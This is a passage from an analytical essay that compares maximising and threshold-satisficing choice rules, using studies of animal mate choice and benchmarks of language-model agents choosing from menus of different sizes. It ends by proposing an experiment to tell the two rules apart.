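Biologists have often looked instead at the order of a female's visits. A female who follows best-of-n is equally likely to choose the first male she visited, the last or any in between, while one who follows the threshold rule and has unlimited time always chooses the last. *Lekking as collective behaviour* (2023) similarly predicts that at leks, the grounds where males gather to display, a best-of-n female returns to a male after visiting many, while a threshold female never revisits any.

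A female who uses a threshold rule but runs out of time does best to return to the best male she has seen, who could be anywhere in the sequence. Wiegmann and colleagues give this as one reason why the position of the chosen male has generally not shown which rule females use.

Uy, Patricelli and Borgia (2001), in *Complex Mate Searching in the Satin Bowerbird Ptilonorhynchus violaceus*, used video cameras to follow 63 female satin bowerbirds through a mating season in Australia. They filmed at 34 bowers, the structures where males court females. The bowers were far enough apart for females to assess males one at a time. Of the 47 females who visited several males and didn't mate with all of them, 35 mated with the most attractive one they visited, as measured by how many other females mated with him. About a third would have done so by chance.

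This is good evidence that females were choosy, but it doesn't favour best-of-n. A female using a threshold also mates with the best male she has visited, because all the earlier ones fell short of her threshold. If she runs out of time, she also falls back on the best one.

The order of visits is more informative. Of 22 females who visited two males and mated with one, 13 mated with the first, which Uy and colleagues count against the threshold rule. But suppose a female using a threshold has time for only two males. She visits the second only if the first is below her threshold, and returns to the first only if the second is worse. With a threshold at the 50th percentile, 25% of females who visited a second male would return to the first, and the chance of 13 or more returns among 22 females would be less than one in a thousand. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, 45% would return,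 and the chance would be about 13%. The bowerbird data therefore count strongly against a low threshold but not against a high one combined with a time limit.

Another 10 females visited only one male. This is consistent with the threshold rule, but some of them may have remembered him, since all those whose mate in the previous year was known had returned to that mate.

Females who visited more males did not end up with more attractive mates. However, each female decided how many males to visit, and those who already knew an attractive male had less reason to look at others. A plot of mate quality against visits is therefore not a menu-size curve, and the result does not necessarily contradict best-of-n.

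Researchers can identify a decision rule more reliably by combining the visits of many females. Kensinger and Luttbeg (2014), in *The limitations of inferring decision rule use from individuals’ sampling behaviour*, simulated visits by females using a threshold rule, a best-of-n rule or a third rule in which they revisit males to improve their estimates. The standard method of identifying the rule from a sequence of visits did no better than guessing. A new method for individuals was right 64% of the time, and one based on population averages was right 97% of the time. The population method could also identify the most common rule when individuals used different ones.

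### Two tests that could separate the rules

Wiegmann and colleagues propose an experiment that changes what females expect. Suppose researchers can measure attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 100:

1. One group of inexperienced females sees two males who score 40 and 50. Another group sees two who score 70 and 80.
2. Every female then meets a test male who scores 60.
3. If females choose a sample size, both groups should respond to him equally, because the males they saw were equally spread out. This is still true if females add the test male to their estimate, since 40, 50 and 60 are as spread out as 60, 70 and 80.
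4. If females set a threshold from experience, those who saw the better males should have a higher one and respond less to the test male.

The test depends on females treating the first two males as information about what is available. If a best-of-n female counts them as part of her sample, she will also respond less to a 60 after seeing an 80, because she would rather go back to the better male.

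The second test only requires observing how females respond to the first male they meet. A best-of-n female has already decided how many males to visit, so the probability that she rejects the first should not depend on his quality. A threshold female is more likely to stop searching if his quality is high.

Suppose females accept only males above the 80th percentile of quality. They will accept 40% of first males from the better half of males and none from the worse half. If instead a fifth of females sample only one male and the rest sample several, they will accept 20% of first males from each half. Females accept 20% of first males overall in both cases, but whether they accept the first male depends on his quality only when they use a threshold.

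Wiegmann and colleagues point out that this prediction holds even when time is limited or females sample different numbers of males. It also doesn't require an exact measure of quality, as long as females broadly agree on which males are attractive. However, a female bowerbird that remembers last year's attractive mate and flies straight to him, visiting no other males, could look like a threshold user even if she originally chose him by comparing several males.

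### Crickets and swordtails

In a laboratory experiment, Beckers and Wagner (2011), in *Mate sampling strategy in a field cricket*, played female crickets three songs at once, each with a different chirp rate, and repeated this with three ranges of rates. Females preferred rates above 3.0 chirps per second to rates below it. They showed no preference between two rates that were both above or both below 3.0, whichever range they heard.

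This pattern could come from a fixed threshold, or from a best-of-n female who finds all songs above 3.0 equally attractive, like the tenant who is indifferent between good flats. A maximiser who always prefers faster songs would not behave this way.

In a second experiment, Beckers and Wagner played females a fast song and then a slow one. Females responded significantly less to the slow song than to the fast one when the gap was 20 minutes, but not when it was 24 hours. Beckers and Wagner conclude that females lower their threshold when they have not heard an attractive song recently, which lets them mate even when only poor males are available. They describe this as a fixed threshold with a last-chance option, although a threshold that falls with time is also close to Simon's adjustable aspiration level. Alternatively, females may compare each song with the last one and have forgotten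 it a day later.

Female green swordtails, a species of fish, seem to compare males with those they saw earlier. In *Comparative evaluation over time during mate choice in the green swordtail*, Bullough, Kuijper and Kelley (2025) showed 30 females six animated males of different sizes, one after another. Females preferred larger males, but their response to the current male also depended on the males they had already seen. Either a threshold that moves with experience or a direct comparison from memory could produce this effect.

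### When frogs compete for the same males

The best-of-n curve assumes that the best male is still available when the female returns. *Mate choice strategies in a spatially-explicit model environment* (Ferreira, Scheutz and Boyd, 2018) dropped this assumption in a simulation of grey treefrogs. Each swamp had 25 calling males and 5 to 20 females, and males left the pool once they mated. A male's quality was the number of pulses in his call, which had a standard deviation of 2 within each swamp and a mean of 6, 12, 18 or 24. Best-of-n females headed for the best of the n nearest males still available.

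Choosing the best of two males raised the average number of pulses by 6% compared with taking the nearest male, and choosing the best of five raised it by 9%. Without competition, the expected gains would be about 8% and 16%, assuming Gaussian values. With 20 females, the best-of-five rule gave almost the same mate quality as best-of-two.

If 20 females each mate with a different male out of 25, their mates can average at most 0.34 standard deviations above the mean, which happens when the five worst males are left over. A single female choosing the better of two males would average 0.56, so larger samples cannot help all 20 females. With five females, the limit is 1.35, which is above the 1.16 that a single female averages by choosing the best of five. A population's curve can therefore flatten because its members compete, even if all of them are maximisers.

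Females that used a threshold had better mates on average (18.5 pulses, compared with 15.9 for best-of-n), but only 61% of them mated. The comparison is also uneven, because females with high thresholds mated mostly in swamps where all the males were good. When the threshold was no higher than the average male in the swamp, the advantage over the other rules was only about one pulse and was not statistically significant.

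Ferreira and colleagues then scored the rules on a combination of mate quality and the distance females travelled, counting mate quality as zero for females who didn't mate. Best-of-n scored highest when mate quality had most of the weight, but the threshold rule scored highest when distance had most of the weight, because females using it travelled 288 centimetres on average, compared with 588 for best-of-n. Part of that difference came from females who found no acceptable male and gave up almost at once, but those who mated still travelled only 423 centimetres.

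## What happens when AI agents choose from larger menus?

In two recent studies, language models chose worse as the number of options grew. Neither basic rule predicts this decline. A perfect maximiser never does worse with a longer list that includes everything on the shorter one, and the quality of a satisficer's choices levels off if its threshold is fixed. We need to know what the extra options were and what kinds of mistakes the agents made before treating the decline as evidence about how AI agents choose.

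### Buying a meal from 100 search results

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. A customer's agent searches for businesses, writes to some of them, receives offers and pays for one. In the larger version, 100 customers look for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating.

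The value of a purchase to the customer is

utility = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. V is the value of a satisfactory purchase, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a satisfactory meal for $18 has a utility of 22. The same meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for has a utility of −18, which is worse than buying nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

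The researchers then changed how many search results each agent received, from 3 to 100. Welfare fell for every model they tested this way. The table shows their percentages for three of these models and approximate figures from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* article on the same experiment. The highest possible welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Change | Messages per customer with 100 results |
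|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | −4.3% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about −8% | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about −21% | over 110 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | −44% | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | −65.4% | 10–15 |

The text of Microsoft's article gives GPT-5's final welfare as 1,400, but the chart description gives about 1,100, which matches the 44% fall.

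If every customer bought something and each purchase cost $20, welfare of 1,800 would mean about 95 suitable purchases and 5 unsuitable ones, while welfare of 600 would mean about 65 and 35. On these rough assumptions, Sonnet 4's fall could come from 30 more customers in every hundred buying something unsuitable.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all these 2025 models with much stronger ones, which may do better. Nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026, and Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* project page still names only GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 in its results.

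### Did the agents accept the first offer?

Most of the models wrote to only a few businesses, however many they could see, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, and GPT-5 wrote to more as the list grew, up to a point. Bansal and colleagues separately tested whether the order in which offers arrived affected the choice. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as satisficing with the first acceptable offer.

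This evidence for satisficing is weaker than it looks. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 choices. The researchers' related test of listing order used three identical businesses. If the three offers were also equally good, even a maximiser might have taken the first, since it would lose nothing by doing so. A better test would vary whether the later offers are better or worse than the first.

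If the agents do accept whatever arrives first, they behave like satisficers with a threshold so low that every option passes. If offers came in random order from one distribution, the first would be of average quality at every menu size, so the curve would be flat. The curve can fall only if, as the list grows, the early offers get worse or the agent makes more mistakes.

The early offers probably did get worse. Bansal and colleagues generated three businesses around each customer's request, so most of the 300 businesses in the market were designed for other customers. A list of 100 results therefore can't consist mainly of businesses that suit the customer, as a list of three can. This means the extra options don't come from the same distribution as the first few, so one of the conditions for interpreting a menu-size curve isn't met.

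Adding unsuitable options can make an agent's choices much worse even if its standard and error rate stay the same. For example, an agent might check businesses in random order, take the first that seems suitable, and wrongly approve 2% of the unsuitable ones. If the list contains only three businesses, all suitable, it always chooses a suitable one. If the list also contains 97 unsuitable businesses, it satisfies only about 65% of customers, because it often wrongly approves an unsuitable business before it reaches a suitable one.

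Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business, so its fall in welfare can't come from looking at too few. It must have rejected most of the unsuitable offers and wrongly accepted a few. About 97 of the 100 businesses listed were unsuitable, so accepting the first offer regardless of content would nearly always have failed the customer and made welfare negative, unless the suitable businesses happened to reply first.

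Agents may also make mistakes more often on longer lists. Bansal and colleagues suggest that talking to more unsuitable businesses fills the agent's context window, the text the model can consider at once, with irrelevant information. Their experiment can't separate the effect of a fuller context window from the effect of adding unsuitable businesses, because the two change together.

A new version could separate them by keeping the share of suitable businesses constant, as the chess analysis did with the mix of moves. If 20% of businesses were suitable at every list size, the agent that wrongly approves 2% of unsuitable businesses would satisfy about 93% of customers on any long list. If satisfaction still fell as lists grew, that would be good evidence that the error rate was rising.

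### One right answer among 160

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions with exactly one right answer among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 candidates. The tasks included finding the passage that answers a question and picking a diagnosis using hospital records. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, much more for some models than others. In a run with 1,000 of the passage questions, accuracy fell from 88% with 5 candidates to 29% with 160 for the small model Phi-4-mini, from 95% to 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99% to 91% for Qwen3-30B.

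These results can't produce an expected-maximum curve. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best option on every list is worth 1, so a maximiser scores 100% at every list size. A satisficer that accepts only a right answer also scores 100%, because it keeps looking until it finds one. Any shortfall therefore measures how well the model can tell one right answer from many wrong ones.

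Some fall in accuracy is normal for any chooser who makes errors, since each extra wrong answer could look better than the right one. To see how much of the fall this could explain, suppose that the right answer is better than every wrong one by the same amount, and that the model's estimate of each candidate's quality has an independent Gaussian error of constant size. This noisy maximiser is as accurate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 160 possible diagnoses if the right answer's advantage is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the error. The table compares its predictions at other menu sizes with Lin and colleagues' results.

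| Candidates | GPT-5.4's accuracy | Noisy maximiser with constant errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 98% |
| 160 | 77.5% | 77.5% (fitted) |
| 320 | 68% | 71% |
| 640 | 49% | 64% |

Up to 320 candidates, GPT-5.4 does about as well as a chooser whose errors don't grow as candidates are added. At 640 it does 15 points worse, a gap too large to be chance with 200 questions. Phi-4-mini falls below the prediction with far fewer candidates. A noisy maximiser that gets 85% of diagnoses right from 5 candidates should get about 37% right from 160, but Phi-4-mini got 9%.

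Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline in accuracy with longer lists. Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text (a token is a word or part of a word) without adding any candidates. Accuracy rose by up to 7 points in some cases and fell by up to 8.5 in others, rather than declining steadily as it did with longer lists.

Position matters more. With 160 possible diagnoses, the three models for which Lin and colleagues give figures chose from the first fifth of the list 46% to 81% of the time, although the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere on it. When the researchers kept the wrong answers fixed and moved the right one further down, the models found it less often. Numbering the diagnoses in reverse made little difference, so the models were not simply choosing small numbers.

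A satisficer who reads from the top and sometimes accepts a wrong answer would show the same pattern. If each wrong answer has a 3% chance of seeming right, and the chooser takes the first answer that seems right, accuracy is 94% with 5 candidates and 21% with 160. About 70% of the choices from the longer list come from its first fifth. But a language model could also compare the whole list and still favour early candidates, and the answers alone don't show which process it used.

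Lin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the loss of accuracy on long lists. In the first, they split the list into small groups, had the model pick a winner from each, and repeated this with the winners until one was left. In the second, they asked the same question with the candidates in several different orders and combined the answers. With 160 candidates, each method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points on both the passage and the diagnosis tasks. The model could therefore pick out many of the right answers it missed on the full list. Asking it to reason step by step also raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell substantially as the list grew.

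### Does the agent respond to the options at all?

A model that always picks the first option has no preferences among the options, but on shuffled menus its menu-size curve is flat, like that of a satisficer who accepts everything. Researchers therefore need to check for order effects before they fit a maximiser or satisficer curve.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tests whether a model's choice depends on the order of the options. Kireyev asked 28 language models to choose between two or three New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, and presented each task in two orders. A model that responds only to the hotels themselves should choose the same one both times. Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. Kireyev counts these five as having failed the test and estimates preferences only for the other 23.

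A model that passes the test for order effects with two or three options may fail it with more. In a check with five hotels, most of the models that had passed chose the first one 2% to 10% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Mistral-Nemo 12B, which had only just passed, chose it 55.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that the preference for early options grew with the length of the list. Experimenters should therefore test for order effects at every menu size.

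The order in which options are listed can affect even a choice between two actions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had language models play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or defect. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

Kireyev's results also show why the experimenter must know what the agent is trying to get. For a hotel that costs around $250 a night, the models' choices implied that one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth from $68 to $1,071, depending on the model. If options were scored only on price, the model with the highest figure would seem to choose very carelessly, even though it was paying for quality. When Kireyev asked one model to reason before answering, its figure dropped from $1,020 to $147.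 An experiment on menu size should therefore state exactly how to score each option and keep the instructions the same for every list.

### Do agents stop because of what they have found?

A threshold satisficer stops when an option is good enough, so when it stops should depend on its judgement of what it has seen. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents stop this way in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. The agents answered questions using a search tool that the researchers could make fail by returning irrelevant text. They had up to eight actions per question, and the researchers asked them separately whether each result was useful.

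The agents recognised the failures but mostly carried on searching. They judged between 97% and 100% of a failing tool's results useless. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one without being forced to. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents respond to evidence by comparing searches of equal length, because bad results and time spent both accumulate during a search and stopping times alone can't separate their effects. They took the chance that an agent answered when every result so far had seemed useless, and subtracted the chance that it answered when the latest result had seemed useless but an earlier one had seemed useful. An agent that stops at a fixed time scores zero, and one that gives up after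 a long run of useless results scores above zero.

The four openly available models run without extra instructions scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score can be reasonable, since an agent that has already found something useful has a good reason to answer. But these agents did not become more likely to stop as they got more useless results. When a program forced them to answer after five useless results in a row, their scores rose to between 0.33 and 0.37.

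Telling the agents their action limit made the smaller models answer more often, but usually on the last allowed action. Doubling the limit moved those models' answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They had matched agents under the enforced rule on some measures of success, so success alone was not enough to tell which rule an agent followed.

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that had found nothing useful, while the buyers in the simulated market had offers to accept. The findings are compatible, since an agent might accept the first offer it gets but fail to give up when no good offer comes. In both cases, it is risky to assume that an agent has a fixed standard and acts on it.

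Bin Tareaf measured such standards directly with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally, both get nothing after a refusal. He offered 12 models nine different amounts, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each. In another version, a player who refused received 40 points, so refusing was better than accepting anything lower. Only one model, the only one trained specifically to reason, set its threshold where it would earn the most points. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never showed a threshold. Fitting a satisficing curve to those three would still produce a number, but it would not describe a standard the models were using.

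### An experiment that would fit both curves

No published study seems to have fitted both the maximiser's and the satisficer's curves to an AI agent's choices. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and some parts are easier than with people. An agent can start every menu in a new conversation, without tiredness or memories of earlier menus, and a program can record every option it examines. The design could be as follows:

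1. Create a large pool of flats with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Tell the agent how the scores are distributed and that its only goal is to choose a flat with a high score.
2. Draw 200 random menus of each size: 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. Shuffle each menu, and keep the largest size out of the fit.
3. Hide the scores, and let the agent reveal them one at a time with a tool. It can return to any flat it has already seen, and it can make enough tool calls to see them all.
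4. Run a second version in which all the scores are visible from the start. This shows whether the agent can find the highest number on a long list when it doesn't have to search.
5. Present some menus of every size again in reverse order. If the agent keeps choosing the same position instead of the same flat, stop there.
6. Show the agent single flats with scores from 0 to 100 and ask each time whether it would accept this one or continue searching. Its answers give a direct estimate of its threshold, to compare with the one from the fitted curve.
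7. Repeat the search version with a charge for each look. With charges of 8, 2 and 0.5 points, the best thresholds are 60, 80 and 90. Check whether the agent's own threshold follows these changes.
8. Double the number of tool calls allowed. A threshold satisficer should stop at the same point as before, but an agent that waits for the deadline will stop later.

The researchers could then fit the two curves to the percentiles of the chosen flats, allowing for random errors as they would with people. The table shows what four error-free agents would do in the search version. If no flat reaches 80, the satisficer goes back to the best one.

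| Agent | Average score, 5 flats | Average score, 20 flats | Average score, 160 flats | Takes the best of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 83.3 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 100% |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 80 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 3% |
| Agent that compares only the first ten | 83.3 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 6% |
| Agent that always takes the first | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.6% |

The maximiser's average is easy to tell from the satisficer's, but on long menus the satisficer's average is only about one point from that of the agent that compares ten flats. The record of tool calls would tell these two apart, because the satisficer stops at the first flat that scores 80 or more, which takes five looks on average, while the other agent always looks at ten.

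A menu of 160 flats is long enough to detect a threshold of 95, which about eight flats would pass, but too short to detect a threshold of 99, which fewer than two would pass.

The researchers should test the whole procedure on simple programs whose rules they already know. One program could take the best flat, another could take the first, and a third could stop once a flat reaches a reservation value. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop drawing answers from a language model, builds on the reservation-value rule from Weitzman's search problem. A language model told to follow a rule would be a less reliable control, because Zhang and colleagues found that their agents followed a stated stopping rule only partly or not at all.

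The closest existing set-up is a game in *LatentGym* (2026), a collection of tasks for testing whether language models learn from experience. The model sees 20 values one at a time and must accept or pass on each before it sees the next. It gets full marks for the highest value and partial marks for values close to it. Varying the number of values would show how the quality of the choice changes with menu size, but the model would also need to be able to return to values it had passed on, because otherwise even an ideal player would have no single threshold to estimate.
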